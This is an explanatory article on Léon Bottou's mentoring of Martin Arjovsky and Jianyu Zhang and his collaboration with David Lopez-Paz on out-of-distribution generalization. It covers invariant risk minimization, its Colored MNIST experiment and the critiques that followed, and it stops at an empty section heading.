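# Léon Bottou as mentor: his students and collaborators on out-of-distribution generalization

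## Bottou, his students and his collaborators

Léon Bottou (born 1965) is a French machine learning researcher best known for his work on stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by adjusting their parameters slightly after each small batch of examples. He worked at Facebook AI Research (FAIR) from 2015 to 2026 and, during those years, also advised doctoral students at New York University (NYU). Two of them, Martin Arjovsky and Jianyu Zhang, wrote theses on how a learning system can keep working when the data it is used on differ from its training data. David Lopez-Paz, a colleague at FAIR, worked with both students on papers about this problem. The two main ideas from the collaboration were to look for patterns that hold across many sources of data (invariance) and to keep more features than the task at hand requires (rich features).

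Bottou had spent more than two decades in industry when he joined FAIR. According to *Biography*, a page on his website, he received an engineering degree from the École Polytechnique in 1987 and a doctorate in computer science from the Université de Paris-Sud in 1991. He went to AT&T Bell Laboratories for a year, chaired a small data-mining company called Neuristique, and returned to AT&T from 1995 to 2002, where he worked on DjVu, a format for compressing scanned documents. He then worked at NEC Labs in Princeton and, from 2010 until February 2015, at Microsoft, before joining FAIR in March 2015. He was interested in cause and effect before the move. In 2013 he was first author of a long paper on counterfactual reasoning in online advertising, which involves estimating what would have happened if the system had acted differently. *Léon Bottou*, a profile from CIFAR, the Canadian research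 institute where he is an associate fellow, notes his growing focus on causation and lists NYU beside FAIR as his institution, without a title.

### The problem

Most machine learning rests on the assumption that new data will come from the same source as the training data. In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) illustrates this assumption with a translation system trained on United Nations documents. Translating other UN documents is an in-distribution task, but translating requests from ordinary users, who write more colloquially and use words with different frequencies, is out of distribution (OOD). OOD generalization means performing well on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. Self-driving cars trained in a few cities and sold in many more need it, as do shops whose customers' tastes change.

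The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Take n labelled examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, and a loss function ℓ that scores how wrong a prediction is. ERM pools all the examples and picks the model f with the smallest average loss:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This formula has no term for where an example came from, but training data often come from several environments. An environment is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital, one year or one camera.

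In a stock example, someone trains a classifier to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. To use invented numbers, suppose two cameras supply equally many pictures, and background and animal agree in 95% of the pictures from one camera and 85% from the other. A classifier that uses only the background is then right 90% of the time on the pooled set. A classifier that uses only the animal's shape is right 80% of the time at both cameras, because some pictures are out of focus. Given a choice between the two, ERM selects the background classifier. If the classifiers are then given photographs of cows on a beach, the background classifier labels nearly all of them camels, while the shape classifier is still right about 80% of the time.

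The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps prediction in the training data but is not expected to hold elsewhere. Pooling the pictures also removed a clue, because an average over all of them doesn't show that the background's reliability differed between the cameras while the shape's stayed the same.

No method solves the problem in general, because training data are no guide to test data that can be anything. Arjovsky therefore describes the research as "a quest for assumptions". He wants assumptions weak enough that real problems at least roughly satisfy them, but strong enough to lead to a measurable improvement when they are roughly satisfied.

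### Two students and a colleague

Arjovsky was Bottou's doctoral student. According to *Martin Arjovsky*, a biography from the Latin American AI meeting Khipu, he comes from Buenos Aires and took his first two degrees there, and Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer in Montreal, advised his master's thesis. He defended his doctorate at NYU's Courant Institute on 17 December 2019, with Bottou as his only named advisor. Bengio and Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR, sat on the committee.

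In his thesis, *AI for the Open-World*, Zhang (2025) recalls arriving in New York in spring 2019 as Bottou's intern at FAIR, after a master's degree at Tianjin University. Françoise Fogelman Soulié, who taught him in Tianjin, had recommended him to Bottou in autumn 2018. She and Bottou had published together on speech recognition in 1989. In 2020, Zhang became a doctoral student with Bottou and LeCun as joint advisors, an arrangement that NYU Center for Data Science's *Jianyu Zhang* confirms. At his admission interview, LeCun asked what he wanted to do. Zhang blurted out "learning with small data", an answer he now calls too fuzzy to understand, and LeCun then asked whom he wanted to work with.

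Lopez-Paz was Bottou's collaborator but never his student. He took his doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the University of Cambridge, where Bernhard Schölkopf and Zoubin Ghahramani advised him, and joined Facebook in 2016, according to Khipu's *David Lopez Paz*. His first joint preprint with Bottou dates from August 2015, before he joined the company. He worked in Paris while Bottou worked in New York, and he brought expertise in discovering causal relations from data.

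Ishaan Gulrajani co-wrote the 2019 paper with Arjovsky, Bottou and Lopez-Paz on invariant risk minimization (IRM), the group's method for finding patterns that hold in every environment. He later built DomainBed, a test suite for such methods, with Lopez-Paz alone. Bottou had many other co-authors in these years, including Agnieszka Słowik and Alexandre Défossez, but co-authorship is not evidence that he supervised them.

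### What the students wrote about the advising

Arjovsky thanks Bottou for his curiosity, his drive to understand and his "vision for what is and what will be important", and adds that none of the thesis would have existed without Bottou. He thanks Lopez-Paz "for teaching me about causality", the subject on which the central chapter depends, and tells him that without him the thesis "would also not have existed".

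Arjovsky also credits Arthur Szlam and Soumith Chintala, who supervised him when he was an undergraduate intern and, he writes, "basically taught me how to do research". He follows Szlam's rule of never making a claim that does not follow from an experiment or a theorem. He tells Christina Heinze-Deml, a statistician on his committee, that her work inspired a large part of the thesis. One chapter grew out of a reading group he ran at NYU with two friends, Cinjon Resnick and Will Whitney.

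Zhang says Bottou advised him "in a rare one-on-one mode" and was patient with counterintuitive ideas. In summer 2021, Zhang stumbled on the idea he calls rich features, ran some toy experiments and asked for advice, not yet understanding what he had. To Zhang's surprise, Bottou "immediately pinpointed the interesting part" and advised him to spend the following years on it. Zhang says there were many such occasions.

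Zhang reports that reviewers rejected every one of his papers at least once before publication, and a 2024 paper with Bottou three or four times. He blames a mainstream that finds this line of research hard to accept. Reviewers may also have had ordinary objections, but his account at least shows that Bottou kept supporting the work through several years of rejections.

Acknowledgements like these are good evidence of plain facts. A student has little reason to misreport who supervised him, when they met, or whether the meetings were one-on-one, and the university's records match Zhang's account on the main points. Acknowledgements are much weaker evidence of where ideas came from, because students write them when they are most grateful, for readers who include the people they thank. Bottou, for example, sat on the committee that examined Arjovsky. Acknowledgements also use stock phrases.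 Arjovsky thanks his mother and brother "for the unconditional support, the love, and the eternal companionship", and in 2025 Zhang thanks his own family in exactly those words.

Zhang's story about summer 2021 is better evidence than general praise because it has a date, describes a particular act and does not flatter him. It also fits the publication record, since the first paper on rich features appeared as a preprint in March 2022, some months after the conversation. But it is one person's memory, written down about four years later, and it cannot show what Zhang would have done with a different advisor or how much of the idea's eventual form came from Bottou.

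### The joint papers

Bylines are a separate record of these collaborations, one that doesn't depend on anyone's gratitude. The table lists some of the papers that Bottou wrote with Arjovsky, Lopez-Paz or Zhang, drawn from dblp's bibliography *Léon Bottou* and, for 2025, ML Anthology's *Bottou, Leon*.

| Year | Paper | Bottou's co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* | Robert Nishihara, Lopez-Paz |
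| 2017 | *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* | Lopez-Paz, Nishihara, Chintala, Schölkopf |
| 2017 | *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* | Arjovsky |
| 2017 | *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* | Arjovsky, Chintala |
| 2017 | *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* | Arjovsky, Lopez-Paz, Maxime Oquab |
| 2019 | *Invariant Risk Minimization* | Arjovsky, Gulrajani, Lopez-Paz |
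| 2020 | *Symplectic Recurrent Neural Networks* | Zhengdao Chen, Zhang, Arjovsky |
| 2021 | *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* | Benjamin Aubin, Słowik, Arjovsky, Lopez-Paz |
| 2022 | *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* | Zhang, Lopez-Paz |
| 2023 | *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* | Zhang |
| 2023 | *Model Ratatouille* | Alexandre Ramé, Kartik Ahuja, Zhang, Matthieu Cord, Lopez-Paz |
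| 2024 | *Fine-tuning with Very Large Dropout* | Zhang |
| 2025 | *Memory Mosaics at Scale* | Zhang |

Arjovsky and Zhang overlapped and wrote one paper together, on neural networks that predict the motion of physical systems. It appeared as a preprint in September 2019, after Zhang's summer at FAIR and three months before Arjovsky's defence. Because it is not about OOD generalization, it shows that they worked together but not that one passed a research programme on to the other. Lopez-Paz links the two more strongly, since he co-wrote the invariance papers with Arjovsky and then, from 2022, papers with Zhang on rich features and on recycling trained models. Zhang reports that the dropout paper was rejected three or four times, which is consistent with its appearing in dblp only as a preprint.

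Arjovsky's best-known papers from his doctoral years are on a different subject, generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator, which produces artificial images or other data, against a second network trained to distinguish them from real ones. When the real and artificial data barely overlap, the second network separates them perfectly, and the generator receives almost no signal about how to improve. The Wasserstein GAN instead measures the least effort needed to move one distribution onto the other, as if each were a heap of earth. This distance changes smoothly even when the distributions are far apart, so the generator can still learn how to improve.

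Arjovsky left these results and his other work on generative models out of his doctoral thesis, although a candidate with such results would normally build a thesis around them. The main reason he gave was that OOD generalization was "the work that I find most promising".

### Where they are now

Bottou left FAIR in February 2026, after eleven years, and is now a visiting scholar at the Flatiron Institute, the Simons Foundation's centre for computational science in New York. Bottou (2026) explains in *Joining the Flatiron Institute* that "understanding AI is more important than just building it." He thinks of current AI systems as scientific models that researchers can study to learn about intelligence, because they know more about how these machines work than about human thought. His speaker biography from the New York Academy of Sciences, *Leon Bottou, PhD*, also dates the move to 2026.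 Profiles at CIFAR and Meta that still place him at FAIR are out of date.

Arjovsky kept working on out-of-distribution generalization after NYU. He became a postdoctoral researcher with Francis Bach at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. His project there has the same title as his thesis, according to the Prairie Institute's *ARJOVSKY Martin*. In October 2021, on a podcast that Imbue's *Martin Arjovsky, INRIA* (2021) summarizes, he complained that people were trying to solve robustness "without having a benchmark that shows that robustness is a problem". According to Khipu's biography of him, he was next a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The biography is undated, so it does not establish where he works in late 2026.

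Lopez-Paz is still publishing. ML Anthology's *Lopez-Paz, David* lists two papers on training language models at a 2026 conference, both written with Kartik Ahuja, a co-author on *Model Ratatouille*. His Meta AI profile describes him as a FAIR research scientist, but the newest paper on it dates from June 2022, so it is poor evidence of where he works now. Zhang finished in 2025, and the NYU Center for Data Science now lists him among its doctoral alumni, with a university email address and no new employer.

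## Invariance across environments: the 2019 paper

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed that a learning system should keep its training data sorted by environment and rely on patterns that hold in every environment. Parts of the idea were several years old. Bottou had built causal models of an advertising system, he and Lopez-Paz had looked for signs of causation in photographs, and three statisticians had developed a test for causes based on invariance.

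### Where the idea came from

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012, revised 2013) studied how the search engine Bing placed advertisements. Users clicked the second advertisement on 7.5% of the pages where the system expected the top one to do well and on 6.2% of the others, which suggested that a strong top advertisement helped the one below it. But when the researchers also split the pages by the system's estimate for the second advertisement, the difference reversed in both groups (4.8% against 5.1%, and 15.6% against 18.1%). The likeliest explanation was that people who want to buy something click more on everything, a cause the first comparison did not account for.

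To reason about such cases, Bottou and his co-authors wrote the system as a list of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes plus noise. An intervention, such as a new scoring rule, replaces one equation and leaves the rest unchanged. Predicting its effect therefore depends on knowing what stays the same. They already knew much of this because Bing's engineers had designed most of the equations. They left the general use of "arbitrary functional invariances" for future work.

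The equations that generate a photograph are unknown. In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) asked whether collections of ordinary images contain causal information. A car on a bridge could not stay in place if the bridge were removed, whereas the bridge would remain without the car. They therefore said that A causes the presence of B when removing A would make B disappear in clearly more images than the reverse. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes this notion as more primitive than the usual analysis by interventions, but perhaps the only option when researchers have little prior knowledge.

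No dataset has labels for such relations, so they trained a neural network on artificial scatterplots to tell which of two variables was the cause. It gave the right direction for 79% of a hundred real cause-and-effect pairs, compared with 75% for the previous best method. They then applied it to image features. In all 20 object categories, the features it rated most strongly as effects of the object depended more on the object's own pixels than the features it rated as causes did. They put the probability of this happening by chance at about one in a million. That figure is correct only if the categories are 20 independent tests, but they all share the same image features and network, so the result is less conclusive than it looks. The view that causation holds between things in the scene, and that pixels are only indirect evidence of those things, carried over to the 2019 paper. Bottou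 lists the two papers together in *From Causal Graphs to Causal Invariance*, a post on his website.

The image paper looked for causal traces in a single pooled collection, and Bottou pursued that approach further for a while. In an earlier talk, *Artificial Intelligence Unsupervised Learning and Causation*, he hoped to train generative models using a distance measure that responds to causal hints. He presented the work on Wasserstein GANs as part of the search for such a measure, but admitted that he did not know how to construct one.

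The use of several environments came from *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015). Jonas Peters had been second author on Bottou's advertising paper. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* starts from the idea that the relation between a target Y and its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs the other variables, as long as nothing interferes with Y itself. Its method, invariant causal prediction, looks for causes by testing for this stability. For every subset of the candidate inputs, it fits a regression and tests whether the coefficients and the leftover errors agree across environments. It then reports only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. If each test has a 5% error rate, the reported inputs are all true causes at least 95% of the time. With only one environment there is nothing to compare, so the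 empty subset passes and the method almost always reports no inputs.

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to remove four limits of this method:

- It chooses among given variables, but no subset of pixels is the cause of a "cow" label.
- It may have to go through every subset, and 20 inputs already have more than a million.
- It works with linear models.
- It assumes that the noise in Y has the same distribution in every environment.

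The complaint about linearity is a little harsh. Peters and colleagues also stated the principle for nonlinear functions and kept to the linear case mainly for simplicity. Peters and Meinshausen published a nonlinear version with Christina Heinze-Deml in 2018.

### Shuffling and extrapolation

Bottou argued for separate environments in a keynote at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in May 2019, two months before the paper came out. The talk's web page, *Learning Representation with Causal Invariance* (Bottou, 2019), describes the goal as finding what several differently biased datasets have in common. In his slides, *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*, Bottou puts the central complaint in a slogan: "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!"

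Researchers collect data under varying conditions, then shuffle the records so that training and test data look alike. For example, the digits in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, originally came from different groups of writers, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets contained a similar mix. The 2019 paper cites a 1994 study for this dataset, with Bottou as first author. Shuffling makes the test easier, but it removes the same information as pooling the two cameras' pictures of cows and camels.

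One of Bottou's examples is a system that detects whether someone in a picture is making a phone call. It labels almost anyone near a phone as a caller. In still photographs this is statistically correct, because people rarely photograph someone beside a phone for any other reason. Films have the same bias, but they also include frames from just before and after the call. Being near a phone therefore predicts calling in both environments, but less strongly in films, and this difference shows that the link is not invariant.

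Bottou argues that the usual robust approach, which minimizes the largest error over the training environments instead of the average, only interpolates among those environments. Under standard technical conditions, the predictor it finds also minimizes a weighted average of the environments' errors, with no negative weights, so the approach amounts to mixing the training data in better proportions.

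He illustrates the limitation with search queries, some of which become rarer from day to day while others become more common. In an invented example, "back to school" makes up 4% of queries on Monday and 3% on Tuesday. If the trend continues, its share on Wednesday is 2%. Any mixture of Monday and Tuesday gives a share between 3% and 4%. Reaching 2% takes two parts Tuesday minus one part Monday, which gives Monday a negative weight.

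A predictor that minimizes the error on Monday and on Tuesday separately can handle this. The slope of the error is zero at each minimum, and a weighted sum of zeros is zero even when some weights are negative. In linear regression with squared error, a zero slope on Wednesday's data means that the predictor is optimal on Wednesday too. This is what Bottou means when he says invariance "buys extrapolation powers". The argument is weaker for neural networks, because the slope can be zero at a point that isn't a minimum. It also covers only distributions that some combination of the training environments can produce, which excludes any containing a query that nobody typed on either day.

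### A worked example

Usually no predictor is the best one in every environment, unless it is restricted in what it can use. The first example in the 2019 paper shows why. It has three variables:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X₁, its cause, and X₂, its effect. There are two training environments, with σ² equal to 10 in one and 20 in the other. Least-squares regression gives these weights:

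| Inputs used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on the cause, X₁, has the same weight in both environments. Its mean squared error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the regression on both inputs has an error below 1 because X₂ is nearly a copy of Y. ERM on the pooled data therefore puts weights of about 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂. If an intervention sets X₂ to one million, this model predicts about 940,000 whatever Y is, while the regression on X₁ is unaffected.

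Other methods fail here too. The robust approach mixes the two environments, which leaves the weight on X₂ between 0.91 and 0.95. Invariant causal prediction rejects even the correct answer because the variance of the noise in Y differs between environments.

Domain adaptation fails for another reason. Its usual methods look for a representation whose values have the same distribution in every environment. But the spread of X₁ doubles from one environment to the other, so these methods would discard the cause itself. Arjovsky and colleagues also describe a case in which half the examples in one environment are positive and 90% in the other. A classifier that must give positive answers equally often in both, and is accurate in the first, can be right at most 60% of the time in the second, even if perfect classification is possible. (The paper puts the ceiling at 20%, apparently an arithmetic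 slip, but the objection stands.)

### The definition and the objective

In IRM, what has to match across environments is the best classifier. Let Φ be a representation, which turns an input into features, and let w be a classifier that acts on those features. Write Rₑ for the average error in environment e. Then Φ allows an invariant predictor, w applied to Φ, if the same w is optimal in every environment:

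w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rₑ(w̄∘Φ), for every e

For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, this means that the expected label given a feature value h, E[Y | Φ(X) = h], is the same in every environment where h occurs. How often h occurs can differ between environments. In the example, the representation that keeps only X₁ meets the condition with w = 1, and the ones that keep X₂ do not.

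A representation that discards everything can meet the condition as well, so invariance alone is not enough. The IRM problem asks for the most accurate invariant predictor:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to the condition above in every training environment

Arjovsky and colleagues connect this to causation by limiting which interventions can create an environment. An intervention may change anything except the average value of Y given its direct causes, as long as the noise in Y stays within a finite range and no variable ends up causing itself. Under these rules, a predictor is invariant across all possible environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y, and this predictor also has the smallest worst-case error. However, the training data come from only a few of these environments.

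### From IRM to IRMv1

The IRM problem is hard to solve directly because checking the condition for each trial representation requires a separate optimization in each environment. IRMv1 replaces the check with a penalty. The derivation starts with linear classifiers and squared error.

The obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and the best classifier wₑ for environment e, can increase as the representation improves. Suppose the representation is (X₁, cX₂) and the right value of c is zero. As c shrinks towards zero, least squares gives the second feature a weight proportional to 1/c, so the penalty grows without limit and falls to zero only when c is exactly zero. An algorithm that adjusts c in small steps would therefore move away from the solution.

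The trouble comes from a matrix inverse in the formula for wₑ, which is E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹E[ΦY], with both averages taken in environment e. Multiplying through by the matrix removes the inverse and gives a new penalty:

‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖²

This is still zero exactly when w is optimal, but it changes smoothly with c.

One loophole remains. Halving all the features and doubling w leaves every prediction unchanged, yet it cuts the penalty to a quarter. By repeating the trick, a model could bring the penalty close to zero without becoming any more invariant. The solution is to fix w and train only Φ. This costs nothing in principle, since Φ can absorb any invertible change to w. For linear predictors, the researchers prove that w can even be a single number, fixed at 1. Φ then outputs the prediction itself, and the penalty becomes the squared slope of the error with respect to that number, a quantity that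 also makes sense for other losses and for neural networks:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the slope taken at w = 1

The constant λ sets the balance between accuracy and invariance, and λ = 0 gives ERM. Bottou describes w as a dummy multiplier on the model's output. The penalty is zero when changing the multiplier would not lower the loss in any environment.

In the example, the slope for the pooled ERM solution is about +0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second. A slightly smaller multiplier would reduce the error in the first environment, and a slightly larger one would reduce it in the second. ERM doesn't penalize this conflict because the two slopes cancel in the average, but IRMv1 does because it squares them before adding. Only two linear predictors have zero slope in both environments. One puts a weight of 1 on X₁ and 0 on X₂, and the other always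 predicts zero. The second has twice the error of the first, so the accuracy term rules it out.

### Colored MNIST

The paper's best-known experiment uses a version of MNIST with misleading colours. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label at most 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green to match its label in 80% of cases in the first training environment, 90% in the second and only 10% in the test environment. A model that relies on colour therefore beats one that relies on shape in training, but mislabels 90% of the test images.

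| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

A classifier that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test, so the ERM model nearly ignored the digits. IRM scored about 17 points lower than ERM in training but about 50 points higher in the test, where it was six points below a model without access to colour. In the talk, Bottou gave slightly different ERM figures, 84.3% and 10.1%. MIT Technology Review reported IRM's accuracy as 70% on both kinds of data, but it was 66.9% on reversed colours.

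The result shows that a neural network can learn from two environments, without being told, that colour is unreliable. The researchers built the problem so that the spurious pattern predicts the label better than the stable one in both training environments, and the result doesn't show how often real data look like this. The researchers also concede that a variant of domain adaptation that matches features separately for each label could in principle do equally well here, because the mix of digits is the same in every environment.

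They ran a second experiment on artificial data, extending the worked example to ten dimensions for each input. In some versions they added hidden causes or scrambled the inputs so that no single variable was the cause. IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than either ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight versions. Invariant causal prediction was too conservative and discarded most of the true causes along with the false ones.

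### What the authors conceded

The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which invariance across the training environments guarantees invariance across all environments. It goes beyond the theory of invariant causal prediction by allowing scrambled inputs and requiring neither Gaussian data nor a causal graph. But it covers only linear models and needs many environments. With d input dimensions and a representation of rank r (roughly, one that keeps r independent features), the number of environments must exceed d − r + d/r. For 100 input dimensions and 10 features, that means more than 100 environments. The environments must also differ from one another in a sufficiently varied way.

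Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. In their own example, which has two inputs and one useful feature, the formula requires more than three environments, but two are enough. They tried and failed to find a similar condition for nonlinear models, so nothing in the paper guarantees the result on Colored MNIST. The penalty is also non-convex, so the outcome depends on where training starts. In his thesis five months later, Arjovsky added some results on nonlinear predictors and the number of environments.

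The paper ends with a dialogue between two graduate students in a Paris café. Eric mostly defends ERM and Irma mostly defends invariance, as their names suggest. Eric's best argument concerns ordinary image classification. Bernhard Schölkopf, a co-author of the 2017 image paper, had argued that recognizing digits means reasoning from effects back to causes, because the writer's intention produced the pixels. Eric replies that the labels come from people who looked at the pixels, so the pixels cause the labels, and this relation should be stable across environments. That would explain why ERM works so well on such tasks. Irma answers that she expects invariance to help when the label does not come from the input, as when an X-ray is paired with a biopsy result.

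They also agree that ERM is hard to beat when some model it can learn predicts perfectly in every environment, because minimizing the pooled error finds that model given enough data from enough environments. In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are random, so no model can predict perfectly, and more data does not remove the conflict between colour and shape. Bottou told his audience that in many real problems, the full input already determines the label in the same way in every environment. Keeping all of the input then satisfies the invariance condition, so looking for an invariant representation achieves nothing. He said that these cases needed "something else" and described the whole project as "far from cooked".

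## How the invariance argument was tested and passed on

The case for IRM depends on four claims: that training data arrive already sorted into environments, that a pattern that holds in all of those environments will also hold in new ones, that the IRMv1 penalty detects whether a pattern holds, and that a model trained this way does better than ERM on real problems. Within two years researchers had found serious flaws in all four, and some of the most damaging evidence came from the people who had proposed IRM.

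### Data without environment labels

IRM requires a record of which environment each training example came from, which many datasets lack. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), working in Toronto outside Bottou's group, used the IRMv1 penalty to infer the environments. They trained an ordinary model with ERM and froze it, then searched for the division of the training data into two environments that maximized this model's penalty. If the model relies on colour, this division puts the images whose colour matches their label in one environment and the rest in the other. Finally, they trained a new model with IRM on the two environments.

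On Colored MNIST, Creager and colleagues' method reached 68.4% test accuracy without environment labels, against 65.5% for IRM with the original ones. The gap is about the size of the variation between runs, so the result shows only that the original labels were unnecessary on this dataset. The method also depends on ERM learning colour instead of shape. When Creager and colleagues cut the share of flipped labels from 25% to below 10%, shape predicted the labels better than colour did, and ERM learned shape. The search for environments then had no colour-based model to work from, and the method failed on a problem that ERM handled well.

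Lopez-Paz returned to the problem at FAIR with different colleagues, including Pezeshki and Bouchacourt, in *Discovering Environments with XRM* (2023). They used Bottou's slogan about shuffling as an epigraph and aimed to "unshuffle" the data. They objected that earlier methods need a first model that relies only on the spurious pattern. In practice, that means stopping its training at exactly the right moment, and finding that moment requires validation data with human environment labels. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, earlier work reached 79% accuracy on the worst group with perfect stopping and 68% without it.

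XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of the data, and uses each to predict labels for the other half. When a network's confident prediction differs from the label, XRM is likely to replace the label with the prediction. Networks learn easy spurious patterns early, so this relabeling makes both networks rely on them more and more. At the end, XRM puts the examples that either network gets wrong in one environment and the rest in another.

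Pezeshki and colleagues then trained models with GroupDRO, which minimizes the largest error over the groups in the training data. Across seven datasets, accuracy on the worst group averaged 61.6% with class labels alone, 70.1% with human environment labels and 78.1% with XRM's environment labels. Nearly all of XRM's lead over the human labels comes from a version of Colored MNIST, where XRM's labels gave 69.7% and the human labels 10.1%. On the other six datasets, both average about 80%. Matching human environment labels without using them is still a good result, but it gives IRM only indirect support. GroupDRO is the kind of robust method that Bottou had criticized for merely interpolating, and the groups in these tests all occur in the training data, in different proportions.

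### From the training environments to new ones

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model of classification. The three researchers were at Carnegie Mellon University and had no part in the original IRM paper. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1. The invariant features equal y times a fixed vector, plus Gaussian noise. The environmental features equal y times a vector μₑ that changes with the environment, plus noise whose variance σₑ² may also change. The learner receives a transformation of all these features and has unlimited data.

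When the transformation is linear, the result depends on the number of training environments. If there are more environments than environmental features, every non-trivial predictor that meets the IRM condition ignores the environmental features, apart from degenerate cases. Otherwise, some predictor meets the condition, uses the environmental features and has a lower training error than the right one, so IRM selects the wrong predictor even if the optimization is perfect.

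The wrong predictor combines environmental features using weights p, chosen so that

p·μₑ = cσₑ² for every training environment e

where c is a constant. This is one equation per environment with k unknowns, so it generally has a solution when E is no greater than k. The best classifier multiplies the combined feature by twice its mean divided by its variance. If p has length 1, that comes to 2c in every environment. The combination therefore passes as invariant although everything in it varies. If scans from different hospitals differed in 50 such features, 50 hospitals would be too few and 51 would be enough.

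The new threshold fits the two-input example in the 2019 paper, where one input is unreliable and two environments are enough. Photographs could require far more environments, because many of their features may vary.

The problem is worse with nonlinear transformations. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features for inputs near the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows, so in high dimensions training could hardly distinguish it from the right predictor. In a new environment far enough from the training environments, it gives the same answers as ERM on almost every example, and its error rate can exceed 97% if the environmental features are reversed there. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM improves on ERM only if the training environments roughly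 cover the possible ones, in which case ERM should do well anyway.

This proves that a bad solution exists, but not that training finds it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that a model can memorize where the training data lie. It does not apply to Colored MNIST, where every environment has the same digits and both colours. Kamath and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for inputs that take finitely many values. If the probabilities in an environment are an analytic function of its parameters (a strong form of smoothness), almost any two training environments reveal all the exact invariances. If the function is only continuous, even infinitely many environments can be too few, because the pattern may change outside the range they cover.

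In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to make the nonlinear case work by adding assumptions. Lopez-Paz's former advisor Bernhard Schölkopf was one of the two senior authors. The paper assumes that, given the label and the environment, the hidden variables behind the data follow a distribution from a broad class called the exponential family. It also assumes that these variables produce the observed data in the same way in every environment and that there are no further unobserved common causes. Under these conditions, it proves that a learner can recover the hidden variables up to simple transformations and then identify which ones cause the label. A classifier trained only on those causes comes with a guarantee for new environments. The paper keeps the aim and the two-input example of the 2019 paper but drops the penalty, and nobody can fully check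 its assumptions from data.

### What the penalty measures

IRMv1 tests whether multiplying all of a model's predictions by one number would reduce the error in some environment. Kamath and colleagues at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago showed that a model can pass this test without being invariant. They reduced Colored MNIST to two signals, the digit and the colour, each pointing to a label of +1 or −1. With the original error rates, the test selects the right predictor. They then lowered the digit's error rate to 10% and set the colour's to 20% in one environment and 25% in the other.

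The table covers the cases where the digit points to +1. Its first two rows follow from the error rates.

| | Colour points to +1 | Colour points to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average label, first environment | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Average label, second environment | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Right invariant predictor | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Predictor chosen under a strict penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 |

The chosen predictor is too confident when the two signals agree and too cautious when they disagree. These faults cancel exactly in each environment, so no single multiplier would improve the predictor and the penalty is zero. IRMv1 selects it because it also has a lower training error than the right predictor. When the colour's error rate rises to 90% in a test environment, the chosen predictor's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the right predictor. Adding environments doesn't help as long as the colour's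 error rate stays below 28% in all of them. A stronger penalty makes the model rely on colour more.

In this example all three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, because the digit always decides the sign, so IRMv1 loses no accuracy. It does worse only in its confidence, as measured by the squared loss. With neural networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, though the failure was clearer in a network that processed colour separately. The example refutes the claim that a zero penalty means invariance, but it doesn't show that IRMv1 usually does harm.

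Kamath and colleagues found two further problems. The first is that exact invariance is fragile. When they shifted the error rates in a three-environment example by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might, the strict version of the method could do no better than always predicting zero. The second is that even the full IRM problem can yield a poor predictor when several invariant ones exist, because the one with the lowest training error may have a higher error in other environments.

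They thank Bottou, Arjovsky, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz for discussions, particularly for deriving the form of the unwanted predictors. A footnote credits the analysis to Bottou, who had thus helped outside critics work out how his own method failed.

### Tests against ERM

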